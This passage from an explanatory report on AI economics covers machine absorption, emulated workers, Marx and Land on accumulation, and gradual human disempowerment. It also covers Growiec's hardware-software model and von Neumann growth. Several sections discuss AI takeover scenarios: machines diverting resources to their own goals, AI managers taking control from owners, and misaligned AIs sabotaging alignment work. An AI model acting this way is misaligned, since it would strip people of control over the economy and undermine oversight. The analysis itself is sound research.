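This is right about ordinary chess programs, and it shows that intelligence alone doesn't make a system seek resources. It applies much less to a system that people have given an open-ended task and the means to rent computers, write to strangers and make payments, because getting more resources is one of the actions open to it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect that within a decade companies may deploy systems across the economy that carry out long, complex tasks with little direct oversight.

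Even then, the incentive to gather resources is not always strong. A game-playing robot that already beats everyone using one computer gains little from a data centre, and may risk a lot by stealing one. The incentive is strongest for goals that can never be fully met, like winning ever more games or being ever more certain of having won. So Omohundro's argument supports Korinek's picture for some machines, and how many depends on the goals they end up with and what they can do in their surroundings.

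### Workers who can be copied

The economist Robin Hanson has analyzed an economy in which the machines are copies of people, so nobody has to guess at their goals. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), engineers scan a human brain and build a computer model that thinks, feels and works as the original did. Hanson calls this model an "em". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and AI systems trained on data have come first, but much of the economics applies to any worker that exists as a file.

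An employer can copy an em as easily as any other file, so the workforce grows as fast as factories can build computers. A shortage of labour then no longer limits accumulation, and Hanson thinks the economy might double every month or faster, compared with every fifteen years or so today. Wages fall too, because someone has a reason to make another em as long as it earns more than it costs to run, and competition among the copies pushes wages down to that cost. Once renting an em costs much less than a person needs to live on, most people have to retire. Hanson expects them to live comfortably off their investments in the em economy.

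He had made the core of this argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where wages fall and total wealth rises. His paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes a similar outcome for machines in general. At first they mostly raise human wages by making workers more productive at the jobs they still have, but later they take over enough jobs that wages can fall.

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib that, after discussing this, he and Hanson agree that people will consume well above subsistence, while the machines, which vastly outnumber them, will earn only subsistence. This is the same division of income as at the human peak in the worked example. Korinek observes that the quantities at that point are identical whether people own everything, including the machines, or the machines are "emancipated but broke". Hanson similarly says in Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be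 Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans* that one cannot infer from supply and demand whether ems would be slaves or citizens. He adds that slavery yields little profit when wages are near subsistence anyway.

Uploaded minds, or ems, might not stay poor. *Racing Toward the Spike* quotes Hanson as suggesting that an upload who made few copies of itself could turn a modest nest egg into a fortune for its descendants. If they used it to buy land, they would move the economy past the human peak by legal means.

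In an Econlib (2016) post on Hanson's book about ems, Caplan objects that employers would choose whom to copy, and would presumably choose humble workaholics who are content to serve. Such ems would be agents in every psychological sense, but hardly any would press a claim on output. In an early paper, Hanson instead expects cheap copying to favour uploads who value life even when it is hard and short, because they would reproduce fastest. Caplan's prediction looks better if employers decide how many copies to make, and Hanson's if ems can pay for their own copies.

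### Is absorption just upkeep under another name?

A sceptic could say that Korinek has relabelled the ordinary account of capital. Machines have always needed maintenance and replacement, and investment has always added to their number, so calling this absorption doesn't give machines a claim on output.

Much of the framework is open to this charge. Korinek lists ordinary capital as a special case, with the same law of accumulation that Solow used. He measures machine absorption in the United States using investment from the national accounts, which was $3.6 trillion in 2018, or 18% of GDP, against $13.9 trillion of human consumption. He thinks this badly understates machine absorption, because companies record most of what they spend on running their systems as a current expense. But American investment also includes new houses, which are for people. Even the human peak has an ordinary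 counterpart, the point at which another machine would no longer produce enough to offset its own wear.

Calling machines agents does not show that they have a claim on output, either. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy with two types of agent, humans and machines, and describes both by the same list of skills, including how well they coordinate with others. But the machines are agents in production and have no income of their own. Firms rent them at a fixed price and can copy them without limit, while people are in limited supply.

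The two accounts differ past the human peak. On the ordinary account, having 200 machines in the example is a mistake, since their owners could consume more by letting some wear out. On Korinek's account it may not be a mistake, because the extra machines serve the ends of whatever commands the land. But the symmetric model barely specifies those ends, and describing a machine as if it maximized its own growth does not show that it would resist an owner who wanted to scrap it.

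Korinek and Lockwood (2026) fill part of the gap in a later paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They imagine an AI entity that owns all the capital and decides how to use it. The entity reinvests some of the proceeds and spends the rest on its own goals, and this spending neither maintains machines nor adds to them. The more patient the entity is, the less it spends. Suppose 100 units of capital become 125 in a year, counting new output and surviving capital. An entity that values next year's spending at 96% of this year's would spend 4% of the total, or 5 units, on its own goals, leaving 120 to reinvest before tax.

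Those 5 units are not upkeep, and whether they count as consumption is a separate dispute. Korinek and Lockwood say that a non-profit running an AI system for humanity's benefit should set them to zero. So the objection succeeds against absorption as an accounting term, but it doesn't rule out the possibility the term would describe, that machines direct resources to ends no person chose. Whether they ever would is an empirical question that the national accounts can't answer. The entity in the model need not even be a machine. It could stand for a few people who already consume all they want and let their AI companies reinvest the rest.

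### Keeping a human share

Korinek proposes three policies for an economy in which people and machines compete for scarce resources. Governments could pay everyone a regular subsistence income. They could reserve some property for people and restrict its transfer, which he calls a human reservation. Or they could steer technological progress, which in the model might mean keeping human labour essential to something machines need.

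Korinek and Stiglitz explain that the reservation would need restrictions because people, who own most of the scarce resources at first, might sell them, either from impatience or because machines could earn more from the same land and would outbid other buyers. For energy, which people use up, they suggest permanent rights to a yearly supply, or an income that rises with energy prices. They doubt that governments could halt AI progress entirely, since someone in a garage might still build the crucial system.

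The reservation looks like the strongest of the three, and the worked example suggests that it doesn't have to be large. Suppose people keep a fifth of the land and own no machines. The economy then supports only about 42 people when *a* = 4, but about 900 when *a* = 100, because better machines raise the rent on the land. This is a fourth exception to the Law of Iron Population, at least when the economy has a single good. People don't need to own everything, provided that what they own is scarce and they can't lose it.

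Korinek and Lockwood add a tax on the capital itself, which the government needs because taxes on wages and human consumption bring in very little if machines own the capital and reinvest most of what it earns. The government then has to choose how much to take each year and how much to leave to grow. In their simplest case, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year, whatever the entity's goals. The tax applies to everything the entity has left after its own spending, so in the example above, people would receive 4.8 of the 120 units, and the capital would still grow by about 15% a year. If people are less willing to wait for future gains, the rate rises to around 11%.

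All of these policies require someone who can enforce them against the machines. Korinek and Stiglitz think people might be able to do so while machines are only somewhat more intelligent than humans, for example by threatening to switch off the computers. They compare people facing much more intelligent machines to a two-year-old trying to assert property rights over adults.

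## The view that accumulation would drift away from human ends

People could lose control of the economy even if every property right were respected. Year by year, owners and managers would reinvest a little more and leave a few more decisions to machines, because rivals who did so were pulling ahead. People would still be the legal owners, but what the economy produced would depend less and less on what they wanted. The oldest part of this argument long predates computers.

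### Accumulation as its own purpose

In *Capital Volume One*, Karl Marx contrasts two reasons for going to market. A peasant sells corn for £3 to buy clothes, and is finished once he has them. Marx writes this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. A merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and resells it for £110. Marx writes this as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus the gain.

The merchant has no such stopping point. He begins and ends with money, and one sum of money differs from another only in size, so the trip makes sense only if he comes home with more. But £110 is still a limited sum, so his reason for the first trip applies equally to a second. If he spends the £110 on himself, it stops being capital. Marx concludes that the circulation of money as capital is "an end in itself", while the peasant's selling serves a purpose outside the market. He finds the same distinction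 in Aristotle, who separated managing a household, which needs only a limited amount, from making money, which has no limit.

A capitalist, in Marx's sense, is someone who has made this endless expansion his own aim, and Marx calls him "capital personified". Marx also calls him a "rational miser", because he tries to increase his wealth by repeatedly putting his money back into circulation, while an ordinary miser tries to do so by hoarding it.

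Marx's account does not describe the motives of most people who own shares. A retired teacher who sells a few each year to pay for groceries is closer to Marx's peasant. The account works better as a claim about who ends up with the capital. After 30 trips that each return 10%, a merchant who reinvests every gain has about four times as much as one who spends half of each gain, so rational misers could come to own most of an economy even if they were rare at first.

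In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), the philosopher Nick Land describes capitalism as a positive feedback circuit in which commerce and industry keep speeding each other up. He sees nothing in capitalism that holds this process in check for long, as a thermostat does with temperature. As the process accelerates, it depends less on anything outside itself, including human purposes. "It grows in order to grow," he writes. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." He doubts that people could intervene, because the process keeps shortening the time they have to decide anything.

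Marx and Land describe a similar process but hope for different things. Marx plainly dislikes the "boundless greed" he describes. In an 1848 speech that Land quotes, Marx supported free trade, but only because he thought its destructive effects would hasten a revolution. Land wants the process to continue for its own sake. He writes that the point of analysing capitalism is to do more of it, and he scorns people who want to slow it down. A reader can accept Land's description without sharing his enthusiasm, and the AI researchers who now make related arguments mostly fear the process.

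Land's description is also partly true by definition. He counts anything that reliably speeds up social change as capital, so no evidence could show that something else, such as a government, was responsible for the change. He also doesn't give a mechanism by which an owner with a legal right to the profits would lose the ability to spend them on other things.

### How a class of owners lost its place

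Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class held most of the capital in almost every society and usually controlled the government too. Industry needed enormous investment in canals, railways and factories, and the aristocracy had the wealth to provide it. Yet within one or two centuries the aristocracy had little or no power, and in many countries it lost that power without violent upheaval. Some AI researchers think that people living off machine capital would lose power similarly, and point to five mechanisms.

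The form of capital changes over time. Capital used to be mainly farmland, which had fairly predictable yields. Factories were riskier, but they earned more and owners could keep building them, while the supply of land was limited. Industrialists who started with much less wealth therefore overtook the landowners. Today's owners of buildings and shares might likewise not own the most valuable assets in a machine economy, which could be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has thought of yet.

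The obvious defence is to own a little of everything. An aristocrat who had mortgaged his estate and bought a slice of every new industry would have kept up. But in an upheaval most growth comes from new firms, and an index fund misses their early years because it typically holds established listed companies. Nobody today can buy a stake in every start-up, and some firms grow without outside investors. Many early industrialists borrowed enough for one factory or mine and paid for the next out of its profits, which left outsiders little to buy. Leading AI companies, by contrast, have so far needed so much computing power that they have had to sell large stakes. Owning a little of everything would be harder if small AI firms could fund their growth from their own revenue.

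Owners also don't capture all the value their capital makes possible. Suppose a field earns a tenant farmer £100 a year beyond his living costs. The landlord knows this, and the tenant has nowhere better to go, so the rent can be almost £100. Then a manufacturer wants the field for a mill that would clear £1,000 a year before rent. The landlord knows farming but not spinning, and his neighbours have similar fields to let. He accepts £120, and the manufacturer keeps £880 and starts on a second mill. Landlords could have taken the whole gain only by acting together and knowing what each site was worth to each tenant. People who lend capital to AI firms in unfamiliar industries would know even less. If a machine could keep what it earned beyond the cost of that capital, it would soon have capital of its own.

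Growth then dilutes the original owners' share of the economy. Their share falls with each round of investment as long as newcomers keep some of the gains, and in a fast-growing economy the rounds come quickly. The owners may still get richer. An aristocrat's descendant with a family house in the country has medicine and comforts that no powerful lord could have bought several centuries ago. Proponents of the argument think many people could live very well in a machine economy for decades or longer while having less and less influence over it.

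The last mechanism is that managers know more than owners. A shareholder with stakes in 500 companies can't follow what happens inside any of them, while each company's managers work on it full time. In practice, shareholders can prevent little beyond the worst abuses. AI managers would work faster than people, coordinate with each other more easily and run businesses that their owners barely understood, so control could pass to machines long before ownership did.

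### The new owners were people

The comparison with the aristocracy has a major weakness, because the aristocrats lost out to other people. Mill owners and workers also had families to feed, so the economy still served people, though different ones and many more of them. The history shows that a class of owners can lose its lead while property law holds, but it is not a precedent for an economy that stops serving people altogether.

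Unlike the manufacturer in the example, who could own his mill, a machine can't own anything under current law, so the £880 would go to the AI firm's owners, who would also be people. Taken alone, the first four mechanisms therefore move wealth from some people to others, much as Trammell and Patel predict. They take wealth away from people as a whole only if machines can keep money, legally or otherwise. Companies have little reason to build machines that keep their earnings, but such machines might still appear through mistakes or malice, or because companies kept giving more autonomy to systems that began as tools.

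The problem of managers is the most worrying of the five because it could arise even if machines owned nothing. But human managers serve shareholders badly partly because they want things for themselves, such as higher pay or a bigger company to run. AI managers without such aims might serve shareholders much better than the people they replaced, though we can't tell from the comparison with human managers whether AI managers would have those aims.

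### Institutions that no longer need people

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues generalised the argument, calling the result gradual disempowerment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, summarises it as humans losing influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, without the sudden seizure of power that most accounts of AI catastrophe involve.

The economic part starts from the observation that institutions have served people partly because the institutions needed them. This need gives institutions a reason to serve people even when nobody in charge is especially kind. A carmaker needs workers, so it pays wages, and it needs customers, so it makes cars that people want to drive. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and a population that mostly accepts its decisions, so it has a reason to run schools and respond to complaints.

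Machines that can do people's work would make firms and governments depend less on people. A carmaker that uses them stops paying wages. People without wages buy fewer cars, so the firm focuses more on other customers, which may be companies run by machines. The government then gets its revenue from those companies and its security from automated forces, and it has less to fear from an unhappy public. Each decision can look sensible to the person making it. A manager who insisted on employing people, or on approving every purchase herself, would lose business to one who didn't.

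Accumulation could drift away from human ends without any machine wanting power. An AI buyer that gets its company the cheapest steel is doing exactly what the company asked. AI systems could be completely loyal to companies and governments, and the problem would be that those institutions were less committed to serving people than they appeared to be when they still needed people.

The wage collapse at the start of this sequence is itself uncertain. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share*, points out that the paper's only chart draws on one of several scenarios in a 2024 model by Korinek and Suh. In that scenario, useful tasks can only be so complex, so machines eventually learn all of them. In another, tasks can be complex without limit, and people keep their share of income from work, at least at first.

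### Owners with loyal machines

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that people in general would lose economic power even if human wages collapsed. If machines do all the work and earn nothing, all income goes to the people who own the capital, and AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, those wages might fall to subsistence because computing power is easy to add, much as in Hanson's economy of copied workers, and governments could tax any excess at more than 50%. Davidson does expect economic power to become highly concentrated in the hands of a few people, which he considers a serious but separate danger.

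He also questions whether competition would push owners aside. An owner can let her machines make as much money as possible without oversight and still receive the proceeds. Competition clearly favours owners who delegate decisions, but not necessarily those who also give up the proceeds.

Defenders of the argument offer a thought experiment in which two rival groups, each made up of people and AI systems, compete for a week, and the more powerful one survives. One group asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible. The other asks for the same thing, provided that its people stay in charge. If that condition makes the second group any less powerful, the first group wins, and its people may no longer be in charge of it.

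How much of a disadvantage the condition creates depends on what it requires. If people had to approve every decision, the disadvantage would be ruinous, because machines might do the equivalent of a long meeting in seconds. If the AI only had to hand over the winnings when asked, there might be almost no disadvantage. The first group could want that too, since its members presumably hoped to enjoy their victory. They would need an AI that actually handed over the winnings, which is a question of alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue what the people they work for intend.

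Davidson thinks that if alignment were solved, at least some people would almost certainly stay in control. He estimates that dozens of people control the leading governments and AI companies. He argues that they would want truthful AI advisers, that the advisers would warn them if they were about to lose power, and that so small a group could probably agree to prevent it. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He describes his notes as very rough, so the figure deserves little weight, but he raises a good question, because it is difficult to say concretely how a president or the head of an AI company would lose power to machines that were trying to help.

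One answer is that people can keep formal power after losing real control. British customs officers still collect money in the king's name, but the king can no longer decide how to use it, as monarchs could centuries ago. People might likewise receive the income of a machine economy in name only. But Parliament's side executed Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to those two. Their powers also went to other people rather than to machines. The example shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is a poor model of a peaceful loss that nobody notices.

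Kulveit gives a stronger answer in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. Even if everyone had a loyal personal AI, he argues, companies and governments could afford to run better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces a better legal team, but can sometimes outwit its lawyers because they are human too. Someone with a cheap AI model would probably lose to a company using the best model it could buy. The company's systems could also share information and work toward a single goal, while millions of personal AIs would represent people with different wishes. Kulveit would still like people to have these representatives and thinks they would help a little, but he thinks people would also need something like a state committed to increasing its citizens' power.

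This argument is persuasive about most people but less so about major shareholders. A company's AI systems are supposed to work for its shareholders, who can vote to replace the directors. If an AI served the company's growth at their expense, they would have every reason to fix the problem. Defenders of the argument reply that this overstates how much control anyone has now. Chief executives and prime ministers often do what their organisation needs in return for status and money, and may sincerely believe they are directing it. If so, an AI built to serve the organisation would take over an arrangement that nobody fully controlled.

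### Owners who stop wanting control

Davidson's reply assumes that people would still want to keep their wealth and influence. He expects them to remain the main buyers of films, news and ideas even if machines produce nearly all of these. In his view, people harmed by manipulative AI would visibly do badly, others would copy those who were flourishing, and the market would adjust. But culture helps form what people want, so if machines produced most of it, owners might come to approve of giving up control.

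Davidson himself wrote the best account of how this might happen, in an attempt to make the argument as strong as he could. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. The models don't seek power, but they pursue some pointless goals of their own, and companies that tolerate this do better than those that don't. People come to accept it, partly because they profit from it, and they feel they have no right to judge an AI that uses some resources to make paperclips. Most customers avoid AI systems that warn them about where this is leading. Sensible investors hold on to some control, but they are a shrinking minority. Each person who goes along gains relative to other people, while people as a whole lose ground to activity that has no value to anyone.

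Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. It answers his objection, because the owners in the story could give their machines better instructions and choose not to. But it requires AI that remains slightly misaligned for years, and he doubts that this would be stable. Millions of very capable AI systems would be working on alignment during that time. If they were reasonably well aligned, they would probably make progress, and each improvement would help with the next. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, and the danger would then be an ordinary AI takeover. He allows that neither might happen, for instance if people solved the technical problem but chose not to make their AI truthful.

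He also objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. People can be selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might serve them better than they would serve themselves. But "human ends" can mean either what people want or what they choose. Someone with an excellent trustee may get everything she wants without choosing any of it. That seems acceptable if she can dismiss the trustee. Otherwise, the economy may serve her wants for now, but she can't ensure that it will continue to.

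### Whether people would resist

Jedlička objects instead that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out opposition. They include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process, so society slides toward disaster with hardly anyone fighting back. Land's runaway circuit also lacks feedback that would slow it, though Land leaves it out on purpose. Jedlička prefers an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

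People may also act on what they expect to happen. If enough depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Fear of losing control to machines could similarly set off political movements and serious conflict before the machines could take over much. Jedlička calls this kind of break a "social singularity" and thinks the most serious disruptions may come from such reactions as well as from the technology itself.

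He is right that a forecast that leaves out resistance is incomplete, and this weakens any claim that disempowerment would simply follow from present trends. Davidson similarly argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond. But time and good information are not always enough. Governments have had detailed warnings about climate change for decades and have still done too little. Past movements also drew much of their strength from being needed, as strikers did, so resistance would have its best chance while employers and governments still relied on human work.

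## The view that the category of capital stops applying

All three views so far assume that economists can tell capital from workers, investment from consumption, and one owner from another. Jan Kulveit doubts that this would be possible in a machine economy. In *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, published in February 2026, he describes economic reasoning as squeezing a very complicated world into perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics that follows is usually right, he says, so the important step is choosing what to keep. Economists made those choices for a world in which only people, not tools, make decisions, and most papers leave the choices unstated. Cunningham (2026) lends this some support in *Taking AGI Literally*, where he admits that in two years of work on the economics of AI he had never really asked what the world would be like if computers could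 do everything people can.

Kulveit illustrates the danger with a forecast that rests on ten unstated assumptions, each with a 60% chance of holding. If the failure of any one would reverse the result, the forecast has a 0.6% chance of being right. In the comments, he put the chance that the central assumptions of *Capital in the 22nd Century* hold at roughly one in a hundred. The calculation works only if the assumptions are independent and the failure of each would reverse the result. A forecast of how fast output grows might well still hold after the failure of an assumption that a forecast of who receives the output depends on.

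### Capital and labour

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) states the ordinary view that computers are capital and that capital has so far produced nothing without labour to use it. A tractor makes a farmer more productive, but it makes few decisions and can't learn another job. The farmer can make decisions and learn other jobs, but nobody can own him or quickly make another. Kulveit argues that AI would combine these properties. Firms could make more of it, as they do with machinery, and it would learn and make decisions like a worker. People might own it, or it might own itself.

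Workers have been owned before, and Kulveit asks whether those in a slave economy should count as labour or capital. Slaveholders in the American South bought, sold and mortgaged people, and claimed the children of those they enslaved as property. They counted enslaved people as capital in their accounts, although these people did the work of labourers.

Counting workers as capital or as labour changes both measured income and how it is divided. Suppose a plantation's workers produce crops worth 100 a year and need 30 of that to live on. If they count as capital, the 30 is upkeep, the plantation's income is 70, and all of it goes to capital. If they count as labour, income is 100 and 30% of it goes to labour. When slavery ended, a huge class of assets disappeared from Southern accounts, though the same people could still do the same work. Whether a worker is capital therefore depends on the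 law, and a change in the law can move income from one heading to another without changing what the economy can produce.

The comparison has limits. Enslaved people always had lives and aims of their own, however slaveholders recorded them in their accounts, while it is unsettled whether any AI has interests. Slaveholders also couldn't quickly produce another adult worker, so workers stayed scarce.

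Easy copying could weaken a common argument that comparative advantage will always leave people with paid work. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still hires him, because typing would take time away from surgery. An AI surgeon could start a second copy of itself to do the typing, and its only loss would be the cost of running that copy. Kulveit points out that the secretary's wage could then fall to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage while comparative advantage remained literally true. At that wage, employers might not bother to hire someone who works at human speed.

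He is right about this, but economists can reach the same conclusion with their existing tools. In Restrepo's model, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, so if that computing power becomes very cheap, the work does too.

### Investment and consumption

In national accounts, electricity bought by a household is consumption and adds to GDP, the total value of final output, while electricity bought by a data centre is a cost of producing something else. If a data centre uses $10 of electricity to provide people with services worth $100, GDP is $100. If the AI were instead counted as a worker who spent a $10 wage on electricity, GDP would be $110, though nothing physical would have changed. This example puts Korinek's comparison of human consumption with machine absorption in national accounting terms.

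A harder case is an AI that spends money on its own goals. Kulveit thinks such spending should probably count as consumption. A commenter on his essay argued that most of it would be investment, because the AI would be buying things to become more productive. The commenter would doubt that anyone had solved alignment if AIs were hoarding paperclips for the sake of it.

Kulveit's best example, which fits neither description, is a foundation run by AIs that a wealthy philanthropist sets up to make scientific progress. The foundation keeps the intellectual property it produces and reinvests the income. People don't help run it, because they would protect its mission less reliably. The philanthropist may later change his mind. The AIs are doing what their founder asked, so most people wouldn't call them misaligned, but no living person receives the income or decides how to use it.

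Since statisticians count research as investment, the foundation would look like a firm that saves everything it earns, with a saving rate of 1 in the accumulation equation. Yet part of its spending is better described as carrying out its purpose. Another reader replied that AIs could just as well invest for human owners and give them the money. That answers most worries about AI fund managers, but it doesn't help with the foundation, which has no owner.

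Economists could deal with part of the problem by adding a category of spending. Korinek and Lockwood already separate what an AI entity reinvests from what it spends on its own goals. But applying this distinction requires knowing what those goals are. A new laboratory is an investment for a company that sells medicines, but for an entity that values research in itself, it is partly an investment and partly something the entity wants for its own sake. People's spending on education is just as mixed, but the education at least belongs to someone who will benefit from it.

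### Countable owners

Market models also assume that one can count the participants. But AI systems can be copied, forked (split into versions that develop separately), or merged, and Kulveit calls how to tell one system from another an open problem.

Suppose an AI owns $1 million and owes a supplier $600,000. It makes a copy of itself with the same memories, so both versions remember earning the money and signing the contract. They could divide the money and the debt equally, or the AI might arrange for one version to keep the money and the other to take the debt. If a public fund gave one share to every AI, as some of the schemes described earlier would do for citizens, an AI could obtain more shares by copying itself.

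Company law offers a partial answer, because companies already split and merge, and the law gives their creditors some protection. As long as people own the AIs, the number of copies doesn't affect who owns what. A company's account belongs to the company whether one copy manages it or a thousand do. A commenter on *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* suggested going further and modelling an AI as a firm, since outsiders deal with its decisions in the same way whatever produces them. But firms might also be hard to define. They exist partly because organising work internally is sometimes cheaper than buying it from others. Kulveit expects AI to reduce both costs, so firms could become larger or smaller.

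How we count copies matters more for predictions about competition. Hanson's copied workers earn only their running costs because they compete with each other. But a thousand copies that reason identically might, without communicating, all hold out for a higher wage. The market would then behave as if it had a single seller.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect copying to concentrate decision-making. A person's abilities are tied to one brain, but the best AI program could run on all the available hardware at almost no extra cost. Small differences between rival systems would compound as the better one gained computing power and improved itself, and one system might eventually dominate. Cheap copying alone is not enough for this, because two competing firms can run the same program with opposite instructions. Copies act as one owner only if they share goals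 or a single company controls them all.

### Hardware and software

The economist Jakub Growiec has developed the most complete replacement for the division between capital and labour. He had a first version by 2019, in *The Hardware-Software Model*. In *Hardware and Software*, Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) begin by observing that all production needs a physical action and instructions for carrying it out. They call whatever performs the action hardware and whatever supplies the instructions software, even when both are human. A bicycle courier is both hardware and software, because the courier pedals and finds the way. In a van, an engine replaces the courier's muscles but a driver still finds the way, while a self-driving van provides both the power and the navigation.

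Output in their framework is

Y = F(ζN + K, A(hN + ψχK))

The first term, hardware, is the stock of physical capital K plus the physical work of N people, who each contribute ζ. The second term, software, is human thinking, where h is average skill, plus digital software, which depends on the quality of the algorithms, ψ, and the computers available to run them. Computers are a fraction χ of physical capital, so they appear in both terms. A is technological knowledge, which people and programs can both use. Production needs some hardware and some software, and the two are gross complements.

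The usual model is the special case in which machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking. In that case ζ and χ are both zero, and output becomes F(K, AhN), an ordinary function of capital and labour. These two categories therefore fit an industrial economy well, but less so as computers take over some of the thinking.

Growiec and his co-authors measured the four factors in the United States from 1968 to 2019. They divided working hours into physical and mental work using data on each occupation's tasks, and investment into hardware and software using data on each occupation's equipment.

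| Factor | Old category | New category | Growth per year | Contribution to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human physical work | Labour | Hardware | 0.8% | 6% |
| Physical capital | Capital | Hardware | 2.8% | 24% |
| Human thinking | Labour | Software | 2.8% | 42% |
| Digital software | Capital | Software | 4.8% | 28% |

The figures are rough and depend on the assumption that people in mental jobs use equipment with more software in it, which is not always true. When Growiec and colleagues added German data on how tasks within jobs had changed, the contribution of digital software rose from 28% to 47%. They also chose the parameters to match average growth and labour's average share of income, so the good fit is a weak test of the model.

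The framework does expose a weakness in the familiar reassurance that new jobs appeared after machines destroyed old ones in the Industrial Revolution. Those machines replaced muscles, and people moved to work that needed thought. That history doesn't show where people would go if machines replaced thinking too. So far, human thinking and digital software have been gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.36. The framework assumes they will become substitutes once AI can do every essential mental task, but its data can't confirm this.

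Hardware would still limit growth. With the parameters they chose, ten times as much software on the same hardware would roughly triple output, a thousand times as much would multiply it by 15, and no amount could multiply it by more than about 61. Once software is abundant, output therefore becomes proportional to hardware, which is the linear economy Y = A × K from the start of the report. The authors expect growth to rise from 2 or 3% a year to the growth rate of computing power, historically 20 to 30%, and labour's share of income to fall toward zero.

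Growiec proposed the framework in a comment on Kulveit's essay as a challenge to the old division, and complained that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups. Yet the framework's main forecasts are close to those of economists who kept the old division. It also has no term for ownership. Growiec and his co-authors suggest supporting people without wages by redistributing the income from computing power or spreading its ownership. People can therefore still own capital and collect income from it, even though it no longer has a distinct role in production in this framework.

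### A third input

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) makes a smaller change: it keeps capital and labour and adds artificial labour to them in a model of how automation might finance itself. *Augmented Human Capital* (2026) combines a similar idea with Growiec's framework. It divides human thinking into skills that a firm's digital labour replaces and those it amplifies.

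A simple example shows how much depends on whether artificial workers are called capital or labor. Let output be K^0.3 × (L + Λ)^0.7, where K is ordinary capital, L is the number of human workers and Λ is the number of artificial ones. Suppose one unit of output can build either a unit of capital or an artificial worker as productive as a person. Once artificial workers vastly outnumber people, the mix that produces the most is 30% ordinary capital and 70% artificial workers, which yields about 0.54 units of output a year for each unit of the combined stock. If the economy saves 40% of output and 10% of the stock wears out each year, it grows by about 12% a year.

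Capital's share of income approaches 100% if artificial workers are counted as capital, while labour's share stays at 70% if they are counted as labour. Under either classification, the economy grows at the same rate and people's wages are a vanishing share of income. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* avoids the confusion by restating its claim in terms of human and non-human factors of production.

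### Which conclusions survive

A sympathetic reader of Kulveit's essay asked for a model whose conclusions fail once some AIs are consumers, or once AIs influence what people want. To him, forecasts of explosive growth and of a shrinking human share of income from work seemed unaffected. The example above and Growiec's framework support him on both. Kulveit replied mainly about distribution, where his criticism is much stronger.

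| Conclusion | Does it depend on the old categories? |
|---|---|
| Output can grow about as fast as machines multiply | No. It depends on whether machines can do every essential task, and on energy and materials. |
| People's wages become a tiny share of income | No, if "labour" means people. |
| Capital's share approaches 100% | Yes. It holds only if artificial labour counts as capital. |
| Income that doesn't go to workers goes to people as owners | Yes. Every chain of ownership has to end with a person. |
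| Saving more now lets people consume more later | Yes. The reinvested income has to reach people eventually. |
| Competition pushes prices and wages down to cost | Yes. The sellers have to be independent of each other. |

Trammell and Patel forecast that full automation would reduce human wages to a negligible share of income, and that nearly everything would then belong to the richest people and their heirs. Only the second of these steps therefore depends on a particular view of what AI is.

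The same reader thought it would be enough to add a short disclaimer that the forecast assumes aligned AI and the survival of present laws and markets. Kulveit rejected this because "aligned" doesn't specify whose wishes the AI follows. If enough wealth went into entities like his foundation, people could end up owning almost no capital even if every AI followed its instructions. He doesn't estimate how much wealth such entities would receive, and owners who want to spend their money have an obvious reason not to give it up. So the example shows that the disclaimer is too short, but not that Trammell and Patel's forecast is wrong.

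## Can machine capital reproduce itself without human work?

How fast an economy of machines could grow depends on whether machines can make more machines, along with the steel, electricity and everything else that machines need, and on how much of each good this would use up. Counting robots as labour rather than capital makes no difference to that rate. Self-reproducing capital is a set of capital goods that can make more of every good in the set without human work. No such set exists today, but the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which one could grow.

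### Von Neumann's calculation

Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel, and production uses up both within one period.

| To make | Machines used up | Tonnes of steel used up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 machine | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 tonne of steel | 0.3 | 0.4 |

This is the matrix [0.5, 0.3; 0.2, 0.4], with a column for each product. An economy that starts with 210 machines and 140 tonnes of steel can make 300 machines and 200 tonnes of steel. Making the machines uses up 150 machines and 60 tonnes of steel, and making the steel uses up 60 machines and 80 tonnes. Both stocks grow by 43% and stay in the ratio 3:2, so the economy can grow by the same percentage again.

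In that ratio, production uses up 70% of the amount it makes of each good. This 0.7 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, which multiplies this mix of goods by 0.7 without changing its proportions. The growth factor is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and no other mix can sustain faster growth.

From a different starting mix, such as 250 machines and 100 tonnes of steel, the economy could double its machines to 500 in one period, but only by making no steel. Production would then stop, because making either good requires steel. The economy would do better to leave 100 machines idle and make 214 machines and 143 tonnes of steel, which would put it on the 3:2 path.

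Only 30% of output is surplus that can go into growth. If people consume 15% of output, they use half of that surplus, and growth falls from 43% to about 21%. If they consume 30%, growth stops.

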